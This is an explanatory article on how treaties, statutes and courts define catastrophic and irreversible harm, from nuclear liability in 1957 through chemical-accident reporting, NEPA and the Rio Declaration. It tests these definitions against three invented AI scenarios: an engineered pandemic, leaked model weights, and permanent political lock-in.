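# Legal definitions of catastrophic and irreversible harm, and whether they fit AI

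## What a legal definition of extreme harm does

Legal definitions of extreme harm, found in treaties, statutes and court rulings, set how bad actual or threatened damage must be before a special legal consequence follows. Lawmakers wrote early ones for nuclear power in 1957, and later ones for spacecraft, chemical plants, warfare and damage to nature. Since 2024 they have also written them for artificial intelligence. The definitions take two main forms. Some use a fixed amount, such as a number of deaths, a radiation dose, a sum of money, an area in square kilometres or a number of years. Others depend on whether anyone can undo the damage.

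Most law does not need a definition of extreme harm, because the same rule covers small and large losses. Someone who carelessly dents a neighbour's car owes the cost of the repair, and someone who carelessly burns down the neighbour's house owes the cost of the house. Lawmakers need a definition when they want a rule to apply only above some threshold of harm, and which wording will work depends heavily on what the rule is meant to do.

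### What the definition sets off

A duty to report works best when it depends on facts people can check on the spot, such as whether anyone has died, because they may be in the middle of an emergency. A criminal penalty needs a more precise definition. The accused must have had a fair chance to know beforehand where the crime began, and the prosecutor must prove that they crossed that point, so an adjective that would be acceptable in a policy statement can be too vague for a conviction. Governments often accept vaguer words in a prohibition that binds only states, but each government can then read the words in its own favour. A judge deciding whether to halt a project before trial must predict whether a later judgment could put things right. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes irreparable losses as those where nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs,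 or where whatever can be done is not enough.

Liability to pay requires damage that somebody can price and a person to receive the money. For dangerous activities, this liability is often strict, meaning that it doesn't require proof of fault. Wagner (2012) explains in *Strict Liability* that a fault rule leaves the victim to bear the loss if the defendant took due care, whereas strict liability makes the person responsible for the danger pay anyway. He traces the German version to a Prussian railway act of 1838. The economic argument for strict liability is that operators who must also pay for accidents that reasonable care cannot prevent have a reason to consider whether to run the activity at all, as well as how carefully to run it.

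An amount of harm can also mark where one kind of liability replaces another. Under the Montreal Convention on international air travel, as Wagner describes it, an airline was strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (an international unit of account), about €120,000 when he wrote. Above that sum, the airline could avoid liability by showing that it was not at fault. The treaty uses the figure to set who has to prove what, not to judge whether a death is serious.

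The remaining use of a definition is in a duty to prevent harm. In international law, the duty of prevention requires a state to use due diligence so that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to other states or shared areas. Due diligence is a standard of effort, so a government that did everything it reasonably could has met the duty even if the harm occurs.

States take on duties like this one through treaties and customary international law. Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. (The Commission is the United Nations body of jurists that develops and codifies international law.) A treaty generally binds only the states that join it, but customary international law can bind a state that has signed nothing. According to the Commission's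 *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule exists where there is a general practice that states accept as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and states must follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not just habit. The practice need not have lasted a minimum number of years, and a state that objected clearly and persistently while the rule was forming can remain exempt from it.

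The International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, confirmed in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that the duty of prevention has this customary status. The court traced the duty back to the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, which concerned fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. It held that the duty covers global environmental concerns such as the climate, as well as damage that one state does directly to another.

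Wording that suits one of these uses would not work in another. A duty of prevention that began only when an employee died would come too late to protect that employee. The duty can rest on the word "significant" because a government can consult experts, negotiate with its neighbours and adjust. If a criminal statute used the same word, a defendant could fairly object that nobody knew what it meant. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) acknowledge that the term "is not without ambiguity" and needs a fresh decision in each case.

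### Threshold tests and reversibility tests

A threshold test is a rule that applies only when harm passes a stated amount. *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, a regulation in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), sets a simple one for employers. They must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, within eight hours, and the in-patient hospitalization of one or more employees from a work-related incident within twenty-four hours.

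Officials choose the number in such a rule and can change it. An earlier version of the workplace rule, on a web page of OSHA (2019), required a report when at least three employees were hospitalized. The threshold is now one, so a scaffold collapse that sends two employees to hospital must be reported, though it did not have to be before. The California Legislature also chose the threshold in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage.

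A reversibility test depends on whether anyone can undo the harm, at what cost and how quickly. For example, the US regulation on approving medical devices, which the law-monitoring site Lexaris reproduces, defines "serious, adverse health consequences" to include life-threatening events and permanent or long-term injuries. It excludes injuries that are not life-threatening and are "temporary and reasonably reversible". The number of patients doesn't matter under this definition, so it covers one patient with permanent nerve damage but not a thousand patients with a rash that clears up in a week.

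The neighbouring statute on reporting device injuries, in OpenJurist's *21 USC 360i*, goes further. It counts as serious both permanent impairment and an injury that needs medical or surgical intervention to prevent permanent impairment, so an injury still counts if a surgeon treats it in time. Anyone who drafts a reversibility test has to decide whether harm that people can reverse only with effort and luck counts as reversible.

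Many rules combine the two kinds of test. The workplace regulation also requires a report of any amputation or lost eye, even if the worker doesn't spend a night in hospital, presumably because those injuries are permanent.

The size of a harm and its permanence matter for different reasons, and Sunstein (2006) proposed a separate principle for each in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its likelihood or magnitude, they should pay for an "option", meaning a precaution now that leaves them able to prevent the harm later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, he argued, they should take special precautions against the worst case. A harm can be permanent without being large, or large without being permanent. The extinction of an obscure beetle is irreversible but may kill nobody, while a warehouse fire can destroy $2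 billion of stock that the owners replace within a couple of years.

A threshold test is easy to apply but leaves out any harm its units do not measure. If the units are deaths and dollars, a loss that involves neither counts as zero, however grave it is. Raising or lowering the threshold does not fix this, because the drafters chose units that exclude the loss.

The reversibility test has the opposite problem because, read literally, it covers every loss. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) pointed out that all losses are irreversible because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he cannot get the afternoon back. No legislature means to regulate that, so the word must have a narrower meaning, and Sunstein found two in use. The first comes from economics and concerns flexibility. When information is missing,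 it is worth spending something to keep a choice open until more arrives. He thought this meaning fitted climate change best. The second comes from environmental ethics and concerns distinctive things, such as a species, whose loss people cannot properly measure against other goods. It does not imply that these things have infinite value or tell a regulator how much to spend.

Whether harm is irreversible also depends on how much time is allowed for recovery. Some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, and Sunstein called the resulting change irreversible "for all practical purposes", although it might eventually fade. A workable definition therefore has to include a time limit. For comparing laws, a useful definition of irreversible harm is harm after which nobody can restore the earlier state, or an equivalent, within a stated or reasonable time.

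The test is loose, but it is useful where a numerical threshold would be awkward. Sunstein cites American statutes on oil spills and toxic-waste sites that normally require officials to have a plan in place before they spend federal money on restoring natural resources. The requirement doesn't apply when officials must act to avoid an irreversible loss, since they have no time then to calculate the harm.

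### Harm in prospect and harm done

A definition that applies before any harm has occurred must describe a risk, so it has to address both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In its 2001 articles on lawful but hazardous activities whose effects may cross a border, the International Law Commission treated probability and magnitude as a combined quantity, though it gave no formula for combining them. The articles cover a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, but not a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. "Significant" means more than detectable but need not rise to "serious" or "substantial", and the effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards.

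The International Law Commission judges whether an activity carries a risk by what a properly informed observer would foresee, rather than by the forecast of the operator, who has an incentive to be optimistic. An operator can therefore be running a risk without knowing it, and an accident that no informed observer could have foreseen does not prove that a risk existed. A risk can also arise after an activity has begun. The Commission's example is a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous because of an earthquake. New scientific knowledge about a weakness in the dam's materials would also create a risk under this standard.

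The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on climate change takes the same approach. States' duty to prevent harm arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred yet, and they must consider the long-term dangers that current activities may pose. The more likely and serious the possible harm, the more states must do to prevent it.

Once harm has occurred, its probability no longer matters, and a claimant must prove the damage, its cause and usually its cost. When the International Law Commission turned from preventing harm to allocating the loss from it, it kept the same threshold word, "significant", according to a document in the Legal Tools database. Despite the shared word, a small chance of disaster can be enough to create a duty to prevent it, while a claim for damages arises only after harm has occurred.

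Compensation works less well for extreme harm than for lesser harm. The International Law Commission preferred prevention because compensation "often cannot restore the situation prevailing prior to the event". Money can at least pay to clean up a polluted field, but after mass deaths, the people with the strongest claims are dead and the company that owes them may be bankrupt.

Both forward-looking and backward-looking laws also limit the kinds of harm that count, and these limits can decide a case before anyone considers how large the harm is. The 2001 articles cover harm to persons, property or the environment, but only if it results from the physical consequences of an activity. The International Law Commission left out harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, and said it did so to keep the subject manageable. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the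 risk that the explosives blow up in storage, which follows from what they are, but not the risk that someone eventually fires the weapons, which doesn't follow from storing them. Both limits matter a good deal for AI, because many of the feared harms depend on what a person later decides to do, or leave no physical trace.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases help to pull apart features that most definitions run together.

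In one hypothetical case, a small group uses an AI model to design and produce a virus, and the resulting pandemic kills several million people. The harm is physical, permanent and easy to count. Lawyers might argue for years about who is responsible, but no one would dispute that the harm was severe enough to count as extreme.

**The spread model.** A developer trains a model that can give that kind of help. Someone copies and publishes its weights, the stored numbers that let anyone with suitable computers run the model. Copies are soon on computers in dozens of countries, and nobody can find and delete them all. So far no one has used a copy to injure anyone, damage property or cause financial loss, but the developer has permanently lost the ability to switch the model off.

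**Permanent power.** A faction uses AI systems for surveillance, administration and policing that used to require the cooperation of many thousands of people, any of whom might have refused. It stays in office indefinitely, and no one can remove it. Nobody dies or loses property. The result is lock-in, which means that a state of affairs, such as who holds power, has become extremely hard or impossible to change. A real seizure of power would probably involve some violence, which would break many existing laws. This case excludes violence so that the only thing left to assess is a society's loss of the ability to choose differently.

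The pandemic meets any threshold based on the number of deaths. It is unclear which of the definitions that lawmakers and courts have produced since 1957 would cover the spread model and the permanent hold on power.

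## Nuclear, space and industrial accidents: thresholds in deaths, doses and money, from 1957

Private companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors in the 1950s because insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act (*Public Law 85-256*), which became law in September 1957. Its stated aims were to protect the public and encourage the atomic energy industry.

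The operator of a large reactor had to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, which at the time was $60 million. The federal government promised to cover the next $500 million. Nobody responsible for an accident owed anything beyond that total of $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 dollars). If claims looked likely to exceed the total, a federal court could divide the money among the claimants and hold some back for injuries that had not yet been discovered.

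The $560 million was a liability cap, the most the liable party could be made to pay, not a threshold test. The act covered any event in which nuclear material injured someone or damaged property, however slightly. An accident's size made a legal difference only if losses passed the cap, because the liable party did not have to pay victims for the excess.

With a liability cap, insurers know the most they can lose. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI developers, arguing that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap and that a company's assets limit what victims can collect from it anyway. Critics of the American cap, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), call it an unjustified subsidy that spares the industry the full cost of a major accident. Supporters reply that it comes with an assured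 source of compensation, which victims might not get, or might get more slowly, through ordinary litigation.

European governments wrote a similar scheme into the Paris Convention of 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 made one available to all countries. Under both treaties the operator of the reactor is strictly liable, and victims can generally sue nobody else, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Victims therefore do not have to work out which contractor was to blame, and insurers need to cover the risk only once. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security up to its liability cap. The Paris cap was normally 15 million units of account, each then worth about a dollar. The Vienna treaty let each state set its own cap of at least $5 million at the 1963 gold price. Another treaty, signed in Brussels in 1963, added public money for the Paris states that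 joined it. The country where the reactor stood paid first, and then all the members paid together, up to a total of 120 million units.

The American act also directed claims to the operator, but it did so through insurance. In a 2021 history of the act prepared for Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civilian reactors, explains that the operator's insurance also protects anyone else who may be liable, so a claimant does not need to sue the suppliers. But the 1957 act did not impose strict liability, so state law still determined whether a victim had to prove fault.

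Congress later moved the cost from taxpayers to the industry. Under a 1975 amendment, the owners of all large reactors must contribute after a serious accident at any one of them, and by November 1982 there were enough reactors for these contributions to replace the government's share. The Congressional Research Service puts the current cap at about $16.3 billion, made up of $500 million from the site's insurance and up to $165.9 million for each of 95 reactors. The owners would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so paying the full sum would take more than six years. If damages exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide whether to pay and where to find the money.

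### The extraordinary nuclear occurrence

In 1966 Congress added a threshold test. Many states still required proof of fault in nuclear cases, and Congress wanted to lift that burden from victims of a serious accident without changing the law for every minor leak. It created a category called the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" and left the regulator to define it numerically. The rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, date from 1968. To qualify, an accident must meet both a release test and a damage test.

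An accident meets the release test if at least one person outside the site received, or could have received, a dose of more than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 60 rem to the skin, or 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the effect on living tissue, and 20 rem is four times what an American nuclear worker may normally receive in a year. An accident at a plant also meets the test if radiation exceeds set levels on at least 100 square metres of property outside the site, less than half a tennis court.

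Any one of the following findings satisfies the damage test:

- Within 30 days, five or more people outside the site have died or gone to hospital with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material.
- One person has suffered, or probably will suffer, at least $2.5 million of damage, or all the victims together at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people have each suffered, or probably will suffer, at least $5,000 of damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

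The value placed on the damage depends partly on whether it can be reversed. If it is practical to bring contaminated property back into use, the damage includes the cost of doing so; otherwise, it includes the property's value. It also includes losses from sensible protective measures.

Once the NRC finds that an accident passes both tests, victims no longer need to prove negligence. Defendants cannot argue that a victim was partly to blame, and victims have longer to sue. The finding does not increase the fund that pays victims, and they must still prove their injury, its cause and its cost.

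The figures are meant to help the NRC decide quickly whether an accident counts as extraordinary. If the NRC publishes a notice asking for information about an accident and makes no finding within 90 days, the accident does not count as extraordinary, unless the NRC extends the period. The NRC chose the radiation levels for administrative purposes, and the Code of Federal Regulations includes a warning that they do not mark the point at which exposure starts to injure people.

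Counting deaths within 30 days allows a fast decision but leaves out most deaths from radiation-induced cancers, which usually take years to appear. The dollar figures have also stayed the same since 1968, when $5 million was worth more than $35 million in 2019 money. Inflation has therefore lowered the real value of that part of the threshold without anyone deciding that it should.

### Three Mile Island

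On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children nearby to leave. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurance coverage was available by the time he gave this advice, and adjusters advanced living expenses to families who left. The insurers also repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families.

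In July 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began considering whether the accident at Three Mile Island, which it regarded as the most serious so far at a licensed American plant, was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A staff panel reviewed the radiation data and held a hearing in Harrisburg. On 16 April 1980, more than a year after the accident, the commissioners granted in their *Determination* (1980) that it was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance", but found that it was not so in the legal sense.

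The accident fell far short of the release test. The highest dose that any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem, against a threshold of 20. The staff also made deliberately extreme estimates, including one for an imaginary person who constantly moved to wherever the radiation was strongest, but the resulting upper limits were still only between a twenty-fifth and a quarter of the thresholds. Lawyers for local residents proposed a more extreme case, a child at the site boundary who stayed downwind throughout the 43 days in which the plant released radioactive iodine, and argued that the dose to the child's thyroid would have been high enough to meet the test. The commissioners rejected this scenario as unrealistic. They said they would treat the figures as a guide and would accept a reasonable estimate in the "tens of rems", but not one that depended on a person doing something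 impossible.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made no finding on the damage test. Residents were claiming for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, and the Commission did not think it could estimate these losses until the courts had spent years on the claims. It also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses that did not come from a substantial release of radiation. The rules seemed to be written for a sudden, large release that would injure people and contaminate land, but at Three Mile Island little radiation escaped, even though the reactor was wrecked and people fled.

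The drafters set the release levels so low that they thought an accident causing substantial damage would almost certainly exceed them. Three Mile Island is strong evidence against that assumption. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, mostly for the consequences of evacuation, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Even allowing for legal fees, that is far above the $5 million in the damage test, so the accident would probably have met that test if the regulator had counted evacuation losses. It would still have failed overall, because nobody received a high enough dose.

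One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, thought the dose figures reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of radiation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed to re-examine them. In 1985 it proposed three alternatives. Two would have lowered the whole-body figure from 20 rem to 5 and replaced estimates of property damage with counts that officials could make soon after an accident, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work. The third would have removed the separate damage test. The NRC's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) withdrew all three and kept the 1968 figures. The NRC reasoned that a 5-rem threshold would cover releases too small to make anyone visibly ill, and that Congress had required separate findings on release and damage. It had also become more confident that experts could estimate evacuation costs and property losses in time.

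Public Citizen, which had asked for new criteria in 1979, criticised the decision in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000). A law review article, *Abolishing the “Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence” Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, goes further and concludes that the law should have no such threshold. The Paris and Vienna treaties support that conclusion, since they make operators strictly liable for small nuclear accidents as well as large ones, without anyone having to decide whether an accident was extraordinary. However, a utility official warned the NRC that even a lower threshold would raise premiums and might eventually make insurance hard to get.

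### Wider damage and higher caps

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 spread fallout across much of Europe, but victims received nothing under the nuclear liability treaties because the Soviet Union had not joined them. The disaster also drew attention to the treaties' narrow original definitions of damage, which centred on death, injury and property. Compensation for other losses, such as the income of a fisherman who could no longer sell his catch, depended on national law.

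Governments widened the definition of "nuclear damage" in a 1997 protocol to the Vienna Convention and a 2004 protocol to the Paris Convention. The term now includes the cost of reasonable measures to restore a damaged environment, if the authorities approve them and the damage is more than insignificant. It also includes the cost of preventive measures and some lost income from using the environment, such as a fisherman's.

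This was a real extension of liability, but it covers the cost of restoration work rather than the damage itself. The operator must pay to clean up a contaminated lake, but if the lake can't be cleaned, the operator may owe nothing unless the authorities approve an equivalent elsewhere or someone earned a living from the lake. The permanent part of the damage can therefore cost the operator less than the repairable part.

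The protocols also raised the caps. States in the revised Vienna system must make at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights (roughly $400 million) available. In the revised Paris system, the operator's liability must be at least €700 million, and public funds under the Brussels treaty bring the total to €1.5 billion. The 2004 changes did not take effect until January 2022.

By then the Fukushima accident of March 2011 had already caused more damage than any of these sums would cover. Three reactors released radiation after an earthquake and tsunami, and damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The revised Vienna minimum would cover less than 0.5 percent of that, and the Paris and Brussels total about 2 percent. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap would be $47.8 billion for a similar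 accident involving three reactors, about half the Japanese figure. A newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, would add at most about $57 million to the compensation for an American accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Such a shortfall can also occur without a cap. Japan had not capped its operators' liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay on its own and the government had to step in.

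The Fukushima accident would almost certainly have failed the American test of five deaths or hospital admissions within 30 days, because residents did not develop acute radiation sickness. Officials have linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the strain of evacuation and displacement, but these would not have counted because radiation did not cause them. The accident would still have met the American damage test, since its $90 billion cost was 18,000 times the $5 million threshold.

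### Falling satellites

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 sets no cap on liability. A state that launches a space object is strictly liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Compensation must put the victim in the position they would have been in without the damage. Governments owe this money directly, which may be why negotiators could omit the cap that nuclear insurers had needed.

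The convention instead limits liability by defining damage as loss of life, personal injury, other impairment of health, and loss of or damage to property. The definition does not mention the environment, so a claim for polluted wilderness has to be made as a claim for damage to someone's property.

A separate clause, Article XXI, covers extreme cases, in which the damage presents a "large-scale danger to human life" or seriously interferes with people's living conditions or the functioning of vital centres. It sets no numerical threshold, and governments could argue at length about whether an accident qualifies. Even if one does, the states in the treaty, and the launching state in particular, must only "examine the possibility" of sending rapid help if the injured state requests it.

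The convention's main test came on 24 January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a vast, thinly populated area. Canadian and American teams searched for months, much of the time in the Arctic winter. Nobody was hurt, although some of the fragments they found were radioactive enough to kill.

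Canada spent about C$14 million on the operation and in 1979 claimed just over C$6 million of it from the Soviet Union. Nobody had been killed or injured, so Canada argued that dangerous debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. It relied on general principles of international law as well as the convention. In 1981 the two governments settled for C$3 million, a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent.

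Because the claim was settled, no tribunal ruled on whether contaminated land with no buildings or crops on it counts as damaged property, or whether a state can recover the cost of looking for debris that might have hurt someone. The lack of a cap on liability made no difference to Canada, because its difficulty was showing that its loss was one of the listed kinds of damage.

### Reporting chemical accidents

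Chemical plants have a different kind of threshold. In July 1976 a plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud of dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, over nearby towns. The current version of the European rules that followed is the Seveso III Directive of 2012. Under its Annex VI, a member state must report an accident to the European Commission if it meets any one of the criteria below.

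| Kind of harm | Main reporting thresholds |
|---|---|
| People | One death; six people injured on site, or one person outside it, in hospital for at least 24 hours |
| Homes and daily life | A home outside the site left unusable; evacuation or confinement for more than 2 hours that adds up to 500 person-hours; loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone for more than 2 hours that adds up to 1,000 person-hours |
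| Land | Permanent or long-term damage to 0.5 hectares of protected habitat, or 10 hectares of more widespread habitat, including farmland |
| Water | Significant or long-term damage to 10 km of river or canal, 1 hectare of lake or pond, or 2 hectares of delta, coast or open sea; significant damage to 1 hectare of groundwater |
| Property | €2 million of damage on site, or €500,000 outside it |
| Other countries | Any effect across a border, if a dangerous substance was directly involved |

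These thresholds are far lower than those for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence because crossing them has much smaller consequences. The member state must send information within a year. A mistaken report wastes some staff time, whereas a mistaken finding under the American nuclear rules would take away a company's legal defences.

The entry for land combines a threshold test with a reversibility test. A spill that ruins half a hectare of protected marsh for good counts, but one that ruins a whole hectare for one season may not. The entry gives exact figures for area but not for time, so officials must judge how many years make damage "long-term". Although surveyors can measure the damaged area on the day of the accident, nobody can observe then whether the marsh will recover.

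Annex VI also covers some accidents that harm nobody. Member states must report a fire, explosion or accidental discharge if it involves at least 5 percent of the quantity of a dangerous substance that brings a site under the directive's stricter rules. They should also report near misses that offer technical lessons, even if these meet none of the numerical thresholds. Of all the rules in this group, these come closest to the spread model, in which something dangerous has escaped but has not yet injured anyone. They work because regulators had already agreed which substances were dangerous and in what quantities.

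The entries for evacuation and lost services are also unusual in measuring disruption directly instead of converting it into money. If 400 people lose their telephone service for three hours, that is 1,200 person-hours, and the state must report it even if nobody is hurt and there is no fire. Because the count grows with time, a permanent loss would eventually pass any threshold. A population that permanently lost the power to remove its government would pass the 1,000 person-hour threshold almost immediately, but the annex counts only the services on its list.

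## Irreversible damage as a reason to act early, 1970 to 2001

Nuclear liability law mostly deals with accidents that have already happened. From 1970, lawmakers also wrote rules that make the prospect of permanent damage a reason for officials to pause, investigate or choose differently before any harm occurs, and hardly any of these rules contain a number.

### Commitments that nobody can take back

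President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) on 1 January 1970. The act requires US federal agencies to publish a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The original wording, still recorded in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, required the statement to cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the action would involve.

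The act defines neither "irreversible" nor "irretrievable." The US Forest Service calls a loss irreversible if nobody can undo it, as when a mine removes ore, and irretrievable if it lasts only while the land has some other use. A hillside cleared for a ski run grows no timber while people ski there. Those years of timber are lost for good, but the forest could return. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court noted that some nuclear waste needs isolation for hundreds of thousands of years and found it "hard to argue" that running nuclear plants made no irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources. A lower court later quoted the passage in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

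The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the clause its most ambitious reading in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). The Atomic Energy Commission was developing the fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The Commission agreed that each test plant needed an environmental statement, but argued that the research programme as a whole did not, or at least not yet.

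Judge Skelly Wright disagreed, mainly because large investments constrain later decisions. He wrote that once enough money has made a technology commercially usable, the investment "acts to compel" its use, and that the research a country does today determines its options in 10, 20 or 30 years. A statement written at the start of the research would be guesswork, and one written after the technology had proved itself would be accurate but too late to influence anything.

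Wright gave agencies four questions for choosing the right moment: how likely the technology is to succeed and how soon, how much is known about its effects and the alternatives, how far the programme is making irretrievable commitments and closing off options, and how severe the effects would be. He thought the answers for the breeder programme all favoured acting early. The programme cost more than $100 million a year, and the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that this spending had slowed work on rival technologies. The Commission also expected about 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000.

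As Wright argued, spending makes a programme harder to abandon, but "compel" was too strong. Congress stopped paying for the main demonstration plant, at Clinch River in Tennessee, in 1983, even though the government could not recover the money it had already spent. American utilities never built the fleet of breeders that the Commission had forecast.

The U.S. Supreme Court soon limited the D.C. Circuit's approach. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining on the Northern Great Plains, it held that agencies did not owe a region-wide environmental impact statement unless someone had proposed a region-wide plan. It also barred judges from using a balancing test like Wright's to require a statement before there was a proposal. The gradual loss of options through many small decisions can therefore escape review if nobody has combined those decisions into one plan.

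In a later case, *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the federal appeals court for the western states defined more exactly when a commitment becomes irreversible. The case concerned oil and gas leases in two Montana national forests. The judges found no irreversible commitment in leases that let the government forbid all use of the surface. Other leases let it only attach conditions to that use. The judges held that selling these was an irreversible commitment, even before any drilling, because the government gave up its power to refuse. It therefore should have prepared a full environmental impact statement before the sale.

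However, NEPA does not stop an agency from going ahead with a project that the agency itself says will do irreversible damage, such as permanently flooding a valley. In 2025 the Supreme Court called the act a "purely procedural statute", according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*. In 2023 the U.S. Congress, in *118th Congress Public Law 5*, narrowed the clause to commitments of "Federal resources", which presumably excludes a private forest or a company's money. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, as introduced, would add that nothing in NEPA requires a particular outcome. The House passed the bill on 1 December 2026 and sent it to the president, according to Speaker Mike Johnson's statement *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026).

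Congress went further for endangered species. In June 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority from completing the nearly finished Tellico Dam, which had cost more than $100 million, because its reservoir would destroy the only known habitat of a small fish called the snail darter. Congress amended the Endangered Species Act that November. Section 7 of the act requires a federal agency to consult the government's wildlife officials about projects that may harm a listed species. The new section 7(d), in *Title 16* of the U.S. Code, applies once that consultation has started. It forbids the agency and any permit applicant to make an "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that has "the effect of foreclosing" reasonable alternatives that would protect the species.

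Section 7(d) lets an agency keep spending money as long as it could still choose the alternative. It can survey the route of a road, for instance, but it probably can't pour the foundations of a bridge that only one route could use. Consultation normally ends within 90 days, so the restriction is a minor burden for most projects. Of the two American statutes, this one comes closer to keeping options open for their own sake, though it protects only options that would help a listed species.

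The Tellico case also shows how uncertain forecasts of permanent loss can be. Congress exempted the dam from the law in 1979, and the Authority filled the reservoir. The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, and they later found more elsewhere. The government took it off the list of protected species in 2022.

### What it is worth to wait

In 1974 two economics papers explained why a permanent decision calls for extra caution, even from someone who does not mind taking risks. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher wrote *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry independently wrote *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. They argued that better information may arrive after a decision, and that only someone who has kept the choice open can use it. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open for this reason quasi-option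 value.

Suppose a government can build a dam worth $10 million. There is a 20 percent chance that the valley contains something irreplaceable, in which case flooding it would cause a loss of $30 million. A one-year survey would show whether it does, but the delay would reduce the dam's value to $9 million.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 − (0.2 × 30) | 4 |
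| Wait a year, learn nothing, then build | 9 − (0.2 × 30) | 3 |
| Wait a year for the survey, then build only if the valley is safe to flood | 0.8 × 9 | 7.2 |

The quasi-option value is 4.2, the difference between waiting with the survey and waiting without it. Delay alone lowers the average result by 1, so waiting for the survey is better than building now by 3.2. An official who calculated only the average result of building today would get 4 and approve the dam because the result is above zero. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this calculation is biased towards permanent decisions because it leaves out the value of what the official might learn.

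Even if the survey detected the problem only half the time, waiting would be worth 5.1. If the year brought no information, waiting would be worth only 3, and the government should build at once. The permanence of a decision therefore justifies delay only if there is a realistic prospect of learning something useful.

The answer also changes if the government can undo the dam. Suppose it could demolish the dam in time after hearing bad news, and end up only 2 worse off than if it had never started. Building now would then be worth 7.6, slightly more than waiting. In this theory irreversibility is a matter of degree, and depends on how much the government would lose by reversing its decision.

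Section 7(d) follows roughly the same logic, because officials investigate for a short time while the agency keeps its alternatives open. But they rarely have the numbers for the calculation. In 1978, nobody could have said what the snail darter was worth or reliably estimated the probability that it would go extinct.

### From the World Charter for Nature to Rio

The UN General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature in October 1982. Paragraph 11(a) is one of the bluntest rules of the period: "Activities which are likely to cause irreversible damage to nature shall be avoided". It makes no exception for cost and does not require the damage to be serious. Under paragraph 11(b), anyone proposing an activity that poses a significant risk to nature must first examine it exhaustively and show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage.

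General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, which probably made the strong wording easier to accept. The Assembly voted 111 to 1 in favor, with the United States against (United Nations, 1982). Eighteen countries abstained, including all eight independent countries that share the Amazon basin.

Ten years later, governments at the Rio conference on environment and development agreed on milder wording, which became the standard statement of the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments that face "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment merely because the science is not yet fully certain.

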